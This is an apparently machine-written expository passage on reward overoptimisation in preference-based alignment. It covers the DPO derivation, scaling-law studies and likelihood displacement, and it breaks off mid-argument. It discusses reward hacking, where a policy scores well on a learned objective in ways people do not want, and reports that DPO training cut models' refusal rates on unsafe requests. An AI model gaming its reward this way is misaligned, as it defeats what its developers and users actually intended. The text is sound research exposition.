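# Reward overoptimisation in preference-based alignment, and methods that bound the implicit reward

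## Preference comparisons, the reference policy and the implicit reward

Reward overoptimisation occurs when training keeps raising a machine-learning system's score on a learned measure of quality while its real quality falls. In language models, it mostly concerns the last stage of training. A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then usually learns to imitate good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In the last stage, developers adjust the model using human judgements about which responses are better. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can choose between two answers, which is much easier than writing an ideal one.

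A language model in this setting is a *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: the probability that the model produces response $y$ to prompt $x$.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) collected several summaries of each Reddit post from the policy in training, its starting version and the dataset's original reference summaries. Human evaluators chose the better summary from each pair. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers chose among four responses at a time, because reading the prompt takes time and offering more responses spreads that time across them.

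Most later methods use a triple of the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. The label doesn't record whether the user chose it for the name, the caution or the length.

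A response that appears in at least one labelled comparison is a *compared* response, and every other response is *uncompared*. Almost all possible responses are uncompared. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives Llama 3's vocabulary as 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a forty-token response has about $10^{204}$ possible forms, nearly all of them gibberish. A well-known dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic has only 170,000 pairs of responses.

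To get from choices to a score, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Zeng and colleagues derive the logistic function $\sigma$ from a model of a noisy judge, who perceives each reward plus an independent random error and picks whichever total is higher. If the errors follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell shape with a longer right tail), this model gives exactly the formula above.

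If the Ramaphosa answer has a reward of 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.3, the difference is 1.2, and the model predicts that 77% of judges would prefer the first. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the prediction at 77%. Comparisons can therefore identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out, and the absolute level is undetermined unless somebody sets the reward of one response to a chosen value.

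The older route to an aligned policy has two steps. Developers first fit a *reward model*, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by a single number, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the dataset. Then they use reinforcement learning to find a policy with high expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

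Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which training begins. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

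### Deriving the DPO loss

Reinforcement learning on language models takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train the policy on the comparisons with an ordinary classification loss, without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. DPO is the best-known example of *direct alignment*. Its derivation is short, and most of the later argument depends on it.

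Start from the penalised objective. Since the KL term is itself an expectation over the policy's own responses, both terms fit under one expectation. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right].$$

Next, define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy according to reward:

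$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. So $\pi^*$ is the closed-form optimal policy for any reward.

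That formula is useless for direct computation, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The trick is to run it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Any reward is thus a log ratio of two policies plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains contains no reward and no intractable sum. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, maximise the likelihood of the human choices, and the result is the DPO loss:

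$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Two names follow from it. The *implicit reward* of a response is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

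positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference policy and negative if less. The *margin* is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss is a function of the margin and nothing else.

### One pair in numbers

This example reuses the two answers about South Africa, with invented probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the DPO experiments. Long responses have tiny probabilities, so their natural logarithms are easier to handle.

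| | Log-probability, reference policy | Log-probability, trained policy | Log ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (Ramaphosa) | −40 | −38 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected (Zuma) | −6 | −9 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.5, so the policy's implied probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is $\sigma(0.5)$, about 62%, and the loss on this pair is 0.47. Before training, the two policies were identical, so the margin was zero, the implied probability was 50% and the loss was 0.69.

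Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The logistic factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ has dropped from 0.5 at the start to 0.38, so the pair now contributes less to the gradient. The factor stays above zero at any finite margin.

With a smaller $\beta$, the policy has to move further from the reference policy to express the same strength of preference. Here, training has made the chosen answer about seven times as likely and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely, yet the implied preference is only 62%. Matching the 77% of the earlier example would take a margin of 1.2. At $\beta = 0.1$, that requires a gap of 12 between the two log ratios, which means shifting the relative odds of the two answers by a factor of roughly 163,000. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value the same researchers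 used for summarisation, a factor of 11 is enough.

### Overoptimisation and reward hacking

People had seen learned rewards go wrong well before DPO, but human labels were too expensive for anyone to study the failure carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true, or *gold*, reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

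The proxy score went on climbing as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gold score climbed at first, peaked, then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, with fitted constants $a$ and $b$, they found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The first curve is a parabola with its peak at $d = a/2b$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their gains fell off more slowly as $d$ increased. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is stronger evidence than a curve fitted after the fact.

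Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to the proxy's errors outside its training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better. This could hold for every pair in the training data but not for the much longer answers that a heavily optimised policy writes. Noise in the proxy doesn't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold reward plus well-behaved independent noise, the gold score would still rise, though more slowly than the proxy score.

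They also tried the KL penalty. In their runs, it stopped the policy earlier along the same curve but didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. They also acknowledge that their experiment can't measure any gap between the labels and what people actually want, because the gold model stands in for the labels.

That rise and fall gives the working definition. *Overoptimisation* is the regime in which further training improves the learned objective while true quality falls. How soon it begins depends on the amount of data as well as on the proxy's size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-$n$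 could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. That is painfully slow: under a pure law of this form, doubling the gain means raising $M$ to its fourth power. (For the smallest proxy a plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, and the experiments selected or reweighted samples without training a policy.)

To explain this, they model the rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, so a label on one response carries no information about an uncompared one. The expected reward of an uncompared response is therefore just the average, and all the gain has to come from picking the best of at most $2M$ compared responses. The expected maximum grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. The argument is an idealisation, because real reward models generalise from one response to another, correctly or not.

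The curve results from *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the learned objective in ways that people do not want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy and a true reward as *hackable* if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Its example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the true reward is higher for cleaning those two rooms.

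"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, if every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. No reward learned from finite comparisons will meet that standard. But the theorem only establishes that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Whether training finds such a change is an empirical question.

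### Why the learned objective survives

DPO may be less exposed to overoptimisation because it has no separate reward model. In the two-step route, reinforcement learning keeps sampling new responses and scoring them with the reward model, which amounts to a search for the reward model's mistakes. During training, DPO scores only responses that appear in the preference comparisons.

DPO still learns a reward. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues describe the policy network as representing "both the language model and the (implicit) reward". They prove that the change of variables loses no generality, because among all rewards that differ only by a prompt-dependent constant, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward. DPO therefore fits the same kind of function to the same comparisons, using the same likelihood, as a separate reward model would, and the implicit reward can learn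 any error from the data that the separate model could.

Training on a pair also changes the probabilities of responses that were never compared, because all the probabilities must sum to one. In the worked pair, the rejected answer's probability fell by about 0.24 percentage points. The chosen answer remained extremely improbable and gained almost none of that probability, so nearly all of it went to responses outside the pair.

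Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write the losses of these algorithms in one form, $g(\text{margin})$, where $g$ is logistic for DPO and a squared or hinge function for the other two methods they study. They describe direct alignment as supervised learning of a reward from which the policy follows automatically. In all three methods, they observed the rise and fall in quality typical of overoptimisation.

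Researchers call many proposed remedies "anchors", but they use the word for several different devices. A *reward-value anchor* is a fixed number, and training pushes the implicit reward of a compared response towards or above it. A *policy anchor* is a policy from which the method measures or penalises deviations. It is called fixed if it stays frozen and moving if training updates it.

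## What sampled comparisons leave undetermined

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so a policy can change a great deal while its loss stays the same. Even a prompt with three possible responses shows how much.

Call the responses A, B and C, and set $\beta = 1$. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which A beat B, so C is uncompared. Here are two policies that would fit that comparison equally well:

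| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, probability | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Steady policy, probability | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Steady policy, implicit reward | +0.588 | −1.609 | 0 |
| Drifted policy, probability | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Drifted policy, implicit reward | −1.492 | −3.689 | +1.504 |

The reference policy made A and B equally probable, and both trained policies make A nine times as probable as B. Both margins are therefore $\log 9 \approx 2.197$, and both losses are $\log(10/9) \approx 0.105$. The steady policy moved probability from B to A, while the drifted policy assigns 90% to a response that nobody judged and lowers the winner, A, from 40% to 9%.

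Any policy that gives C a probability $c$ below 1 and splits the rest nine to one between A and B also has a loss of 0.105. No number of further comparisons between A and B can distinguish these policies, but a comparison that includes C can. If A also beat C, the loss on that pair would be 0.44 for the steady policy and 3.04 for the drifted one.

The KL divergence from the reference policy does tell the two apart: it is 0.29 for the steady policy and 1.18 for the drifted one. Since DPO's derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty, it may seem odd that the loss can't distinguish them. The reason is that DPO fits the reward and the policy together. Every policy is the exact optimum of the penalised objective for its own implicit reward, and the drifted policy is optimal if C deserves a reward 3.0 higher than A. Nothing in the data contradicts that. (Proximalized preference optimisation,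 a later method, starts by splitting the DPO loss into two terms in order to locate the missing constraint.)

### What normalisation forces

Probabilities must sum to one, and this does restrict the implicit rewards. Dividing an implicit reward by $\beta$ and exponentiating it recovers the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Averaging that ratio over responses from the reference policy gives

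$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\right] = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 1.$$

For the drifted policy the ratios are 0.225, 0.025 and 4.5, and their weighted average is $0.09 + 0.01 + 0.90 = 1$.

If every compared response loses probability, some uncompared response must gain. Let $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $p_\theta$ be the total probability of the compared responses before and after training. The average ratio among the uncompared responses, weighted by the reference policy, is then $(1 - p_\theta)/(1 - p_{\mathrm{ref}})$. In the three-response example this is $0.90/0.20 = 4.5$, and all of the gain goes to C because it is the only uncompared response.

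With real responses, the gain that normalisation forces on uncompared responses is usually tiny. The two answers about the South African president had a combined probability of about 0.25% under the reference policy. If both fell to zero, the average uncompared response would become only about 0.25% more probable. So normalisation can't explain large shifts in probability among uncompared responses. It allows them, because probability can move between these responses without affecting the loss, but something else has to cause them.

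The identity also caps each implicit reward. No single term of the sum can exceed one, so

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) \le \beta \log \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

C's cap in the example is $\log 5 \approx 1.61$, and the drifted policy has nearly reached it. The cap is very loose for rare text. If the reference policy gives a forty-token string of gibberish a probability of $10^{-204}$, the string's implicit reward at $\beta = 0.1$ could rise to 47, although a margin of 1.2 is enough to express a 77% preference. In the other direction, a response's implicit reward goes to minus infinity as its probability under the trained policy goes to zero.

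Two more facts follow from the same line of algebra. Because the ratios are positive and average one, at most a fraction $e^{-t/\beta}$ of the reference policy's responses can have an implicit reward of $t$ or more. At $\beta = 0.1$, no more than one response in 22,000 can have an implicit reward of 1. Grossly inflated rewards can therefore exist only on responses that the reference policy hardly ever produces, which a dataset sampled from that policy will hardly ever contain. (Statistical error on such rarely sampled responses is a problem in its own right.)

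By Jensen's inequality, the average implicit reward under the reference policy is never above zero. It equals $-\beta$ times the KL divergence measured in the opposite direction, from the trained policy to the reference policy. If the reference policy wrote both responses in each new pair, a trained policy will on average give those pairs a negative total implicit reward. A modest fall in the probability of both responses is therefore not by itself a sign that training has gone wrong.

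### Why clean labels push the margin to infinity

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of judges prefer A to B, and that the dataset records all of their votes. For a margin $m$, the expected loss is

$$-\,p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m),$$

which has its minimum at $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If nine judges in ten prefer A, the best margin is $\log 9$, so the steady and drifted policies are both perfect solutions.

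If every judge prefers A, only the first term remains. Its slope is $-\sigma(-m)$, which is negative at every finite margin, so a larger margin always lowers the loss and no minimum exists. Since A's implicit reward is capped (here at $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$), the margin can grow without bound only if B's probability goes to zero. A's probability could end up anywhere, and could even go to zero too if B's did so faster.

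Preference datasets usually hold one label per pair, so even a pair on which people would split six to four looks unanimous. A larger $\beta$ doesn't fix this, because the loss still falls as long as the margin grows. In practice, the margin is limited because one model has to fit many pairs at once and because developers stop training. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) takes a margin of 5 as the practical stopping point of a logistic loss, because the weight on the gradient has by then dropped to about 1% of its initial value. Bounded-DPO, a later remedy, limits how much the falling probability of a rejected response can contribute to the margin.

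### From what the loss permits to what training does

Training won't necessarily find the drifted policy. One example is a model that has a separate adjustable score for each of the three responses and uses a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. A gradient step on the DPO loss raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. By the time the margin reaches $\log 9$, the probabilities are 0.78, 0.09 and 0.13. C has lost probability, and A has gained at every step. Gradient descent therefore stays far from the drifted policy in this model, even though the loss permits that policy.

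A language model computes the scores of all responses from shared parameters, so a training step that changes one response's score changes others too. As an extreme case, let A be "No", B "Never" and C "Yes", and suppose training can adjust only one number, $h$, which represents negativity. Each response's log-score changes by $h$ times its own coefficient, which is 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" lowers $h$, which raises the log-score of "Yes". When the margin reaches $\log 9$, the probabilities are 0.024 for "No", 0.003 for "Never" and 0.973 for "Yes". The loss is again 0.105.

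The coefficients are invented, but real models do this. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the term *likelihood displacement* for training in which the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses both fall. Others had already noticed the effect and attributed it to limited model capacity, long responses or interference between many training examples. To remove those complications, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models on one-token responses to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement.

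Displacement still occurred in every run. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability moved to variants such as lower-case "yes". These figures are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts. The researchers call a harmless shift benign and a shift to a worse answer catastrophic, but the loss does not depend on which one occurs.

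Their explanation is a more general version of the one-number model. A language model computes a hidden state, a vector that summarises the text so far, and scores each token $z$ by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector $W_z$. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the log-probability of a token outside the pair changes at a rate proportional to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle,$$

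plus a term that is the same for all such tokens. If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors, most of what they share cancels in the subtraction. The remainder can point towards an unrelated token or an opposite one. (The proof treats hidden states as freely trainable, which is a simplification.)

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden states. It sums the hidden states over each response, takes the inner product of the two sums and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They tested whether this score predicts displacement by training separately on subsets of 512 pairs at five levels of similarity, taken from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For every model, the chosen responses lost more probability at each higher level of similarity, and on the least similar pairs they gained probability. Every run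 used the same loss function, so it can't account for the difference.

The consequences were worst when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request from the model itself and marked refusals as better. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs compared one refusal with another. DPO cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised term that rewards imitation of the chosen response also prevented it, but raised refusal rates by less. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so displacement may often be benign there.

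### The one-step theorem

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, put the role of shared parameters into one formula. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses with respect to the model's parameters. After one small DPO step on that pair with learning rate $\eta$, the probabilities change by approximately

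$$\Delta\pi(y_w) = k\,\pi(y_w)\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right), \qquad \Delta\pi(y_l) = k\,\pi(y_l)\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\right),$$

where $k = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. In the formula for the chosen response, $\|g_w\|^2$ is the direct effect of raising it and $g_w \cdot g_l$ is the side effect of lowering the rejected one. If the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response has the longer one, the side effect can win, and the chosen response loses probability. The rejected response then falls by a larger factor. The margin still grows, because its change is proportional to $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which can't be negative.

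The formula fits what Jian and colleagues saw when they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, as $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$ went from positive to negative.

The difference between the two probabilities, $\pi(y_w) - \pi(y_l)$, can shrink, although the paper claims it never does. In the "No" and "Never" model, the difference grows from zero to 0.14 and then shrinks to 0.02, while the ratio keeps rising. The proof relies on an inequality that reverses when $g_w \cdot g_l$ is positive, which is also the only case in which the chosen response can lose probability.

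The other claim is that when the chosen response loses probability, most of the lost probability goes to the response that was already the most probable. The proof assumes that every other response outside the pair has a probability that starts and stays near zero, and the claim then follows by elimination. But a language model can spread most of its probability over a vast number of individually improbable responses, and the theorem doesn't determine what happens to those.

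Their experiment on one prompt directly supports a narrower claim, that a response left out of the comparisons can become more probable even when training works as intended on the compared ones. They asked the same Qwen model for $11 \times 12$, sampled 500 responses, and trained with DPO on five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's most probable response. The correct responses became more probable and the incorrect ones less probable, but the omitted response also became more probable.

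The proposed remedy combines the preference loss with a supervised loss and adds a penalty when the rejected response's gradient is longer than the chosen one's. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Qwen model solved 44.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 35.4% after ordinary DPO and 49.3% with the remedy. Llama-3.2-1B solved 50.5%, 49.6% and 54.4%, respectively. These results fit the proposed account of DPO, but the remedy changes several things at once, so they don't show that stray probability caused the drop in accuracy after DPO.

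### Equal margins, different outcomes

More recent measurements cover uncompared text more directly. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained several models on 5,001 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. They then measured the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and also of unrelated texts: answers to other prompts, ordinary sentences, and shuffled words. For Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, the average changes from the reference policy were:

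| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

These are differences in natural logarithms, before multiplication by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's gap of 14.45 is a margin of only about 1.4. In reaching that margin, training made a typical chosen response roughly 150,000 times less probable and raised the log-probability of the model's most probable output by 5.85.

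IPO and Gate-DPO reached the same gap of 8.48, but chosen responses lost probability under IPO and gained it under Gate-DPO. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed, finite gap. Gate-DPO, Mouiche and Bahi's own method, shrinks the rejected response's contribution to the loss once that response's tokens have become very improbable. This weakens the downward push on the rejected response and keeps the margin in the loss from growing too fast, so the gradient that raises the chosen response fades more slowly.

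Displacement depends on the model and the data as much as on the method. With DPO on the same dialogue data, chosen responses changed by −6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but only by −0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's chosen responses rose by 1.13. All of these runs minimised the same loss, so a developer can't predict displacement from the formula.

The exact sizes may be unreliable, because an appendix to the paper gives −4.84, not −11.90, for what appears to be the same DPO run on Pythia-410M. The fall in the likelihood of unrelated texts is also hard to interpret, since making shuffled words less likely does no harm. To compare quality, Mouiche and Bahi had GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 choose which of two answers to each of 30 prompts was closer in meaning to a reference answer. The gated versions won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time, but many answers on both sides were repetitive nonsense.

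### A shift that cancels out of the margin

Li and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing hidden states before and after preference training. They found that much of the change was a single vector, nearly the same at every position, for every prompt, and for both chosen and rejected responses. A shift of this kind lowers both responses' scores by similar amounts, so most of its effect cancels in the margin and the loss does little to restrain it.

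Their main experiments used a loss that, unlike DPO's, scores a response by its average log-probability per token and has no reference policy. They trained Llama-2-7B on driving decisions, each with four responses ranked by how severe the consequences would be. The trained model put the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but almost every text it generated collapsed into repeating one meaningless token, "textt". The same kind of collapse occurred in 14 of the 17 base models they tried, though some needed up to six times as much training.

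Adding the shared shift to untrained copies of the model's hidden states tested whether it caused the collapse. In the four collapsed models measured, this lowered the scores of chosen and rejected responses by 15 to 65 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm) but changed the difference between them by no more than 2.7. Adding the shift to an untreated base model made it repeat the token on every test prompt, whereas adding random vectors of the same length did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the token scores of the collapsed Llama-2 model cut the share of degenerate outputs from 100% to zero. These interventions are much stronger evidence that the shift causes the collapse than a correlation between the two would be.

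Llama-2-7B trained on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ didn't collapse. It stayed fluent even with three times the usual amount of training, and a separate reward model scored its answers above the base model's on about two-thirds of prompts. Adding a reference policy to the per-token loss didn't prevent collapse, so the reference policy alone may not explain why DPO stayed stable.

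Li and colleagues attribute the difference between DPO and their per-token loss to the size of the gap at which the gradient fades. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, and responses in their data averaged 182 tokens. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 5 is a gap of 50 nats, or about 0.3 nats per token. Their per-token loss, at $\beta = 0.12$, keeps a substantial gradient until the gap reaches about 42 nats per token. In the base models, the eventual collapse token was typically 17 to 39 nats below the most likely token.

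This account does not easily explain the results for SimPO, which also averages over tokens and uses no reference policy. SimPO's gradient fades at a gap of about 2.4 nats per token, yet it collapsed on both Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 with three times the usual training and all parameters trainable. A small stopping gap seems to slow the shared shift without limiting its eventual size, which makes sense if the shift hardly affects the gap.

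Where the probability goes also differs between studies. It went to the response that was already most probable in the multiplication test, to a word of opposite meaning in some of the single-token runs, and here to tokens that the base model almost never used. Razin and colleagues say they can't describe in general which long responses will gain probability. A developer has to sample from the trained model to find out, because accuracy on held-out comparisons can be misleading. Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, Li and colleagues found that the better a run ranked held-out pairs, the less often two outside reward models scored its text above the base model's, with rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79. Those runs used different losses, so better ranking may not have caused the worse text. But the collapsed SimPO runs, in which 80% to 86% of samples were degenerate, had the best held-out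 ranking of any UltraFeedback run on their base models.

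## How overoptimisation is measured in direct alignment

Gao and colleagues had two separate reward models, so they could see the proxy score rise while the gold score fell. Direct alignment has no separate proxy score to plot, and the margins on the training pairs are a poor guide to the quality of new text. Experimenters therefore sample responses from the trained policy and plot their quality against the policy's distance from the reference policy.

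They freeze a fine-tuned model as the reference policy, then train several copies of it on the same comparisons, each with a different $\beta$, and save checkpoints (copies of the model at intermediate points). Each checkpoint writes responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to held-out prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The average log ratio of these responses estimates the KL divergence:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)}, \qquad y_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i).$$

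A judge, often a stronger language model, rates the same responses, and each checkpoint becomes one point on a plot of quality against divergence. Varying $\beta$ spreads the runs over a wide range of divergences. When there is overoptimisation, quality rises and then falls as the divergence grows.

### The Pythia experiments

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured overoptimisation in Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO, IPO and SLiC on TL;DR, a set of 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. SLiC's loss is $\max(0, 1 - \text{margin})$, so a pair stops affecting training once its margin reaches 1. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of method and size, giving 63 runs of one epoch (a single pass through the data). At each checkpoint, the model summarised 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 Turbo chose between the model's summary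 and the one in the dataset. The two summaries appeared in random order because such judges tend to favour one position.

Win rates rose and then fell under all three losses. In most runs with weak regularisation towards the reference policy, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best a quarter of the way through the epoch, after about 23,000 comparisons. They then got worse while the KL divergence kept rising.

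Model size strongly affected overoptimisation. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference policy at the same $\beta$ and started to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest model lost less quality at high divergence, and it showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO.

IPO also reached lower divergences than DPO and SLiC at the same $\beta$, while those two methods behaved alike. IPO's loss pulls every margin towards a fixed value, which may explain its advantage. SLiC gained no similar benefit even though it also has a finite stopping point, but unlike IPO, it does not pull a margin back when it overshoots.

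With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a small dip between two checkpoints is weak evidence of overoptimisation. Stronger evidence is that the win-rate curve has the same shape across losses and model sizes, and Rafailov and colleagues found that shape again when they trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data with DPO and SLiC.

They also fitted the logarithmic curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence, like the best-of-$n$ parabola, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't determine its exact formula.

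### Why the training statistics are poor guides

An obvious check that takes little compute is how often the implicit reward ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between this accuracy and the win rate under DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss was no more useful, so a developer can't find the best checkpoint by choosing the one with the lowest loss.

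They suggest a mechanism that starts from the way a language model writes, one token at a time. Suppose the model's score for a token reflects an estimate, $Q$, of how valuable it would be to continue with that token. The estimate for a token in a compared response then includes the term

$$\beta \log \sum_{z} e^{Q(z)/\beta},$$

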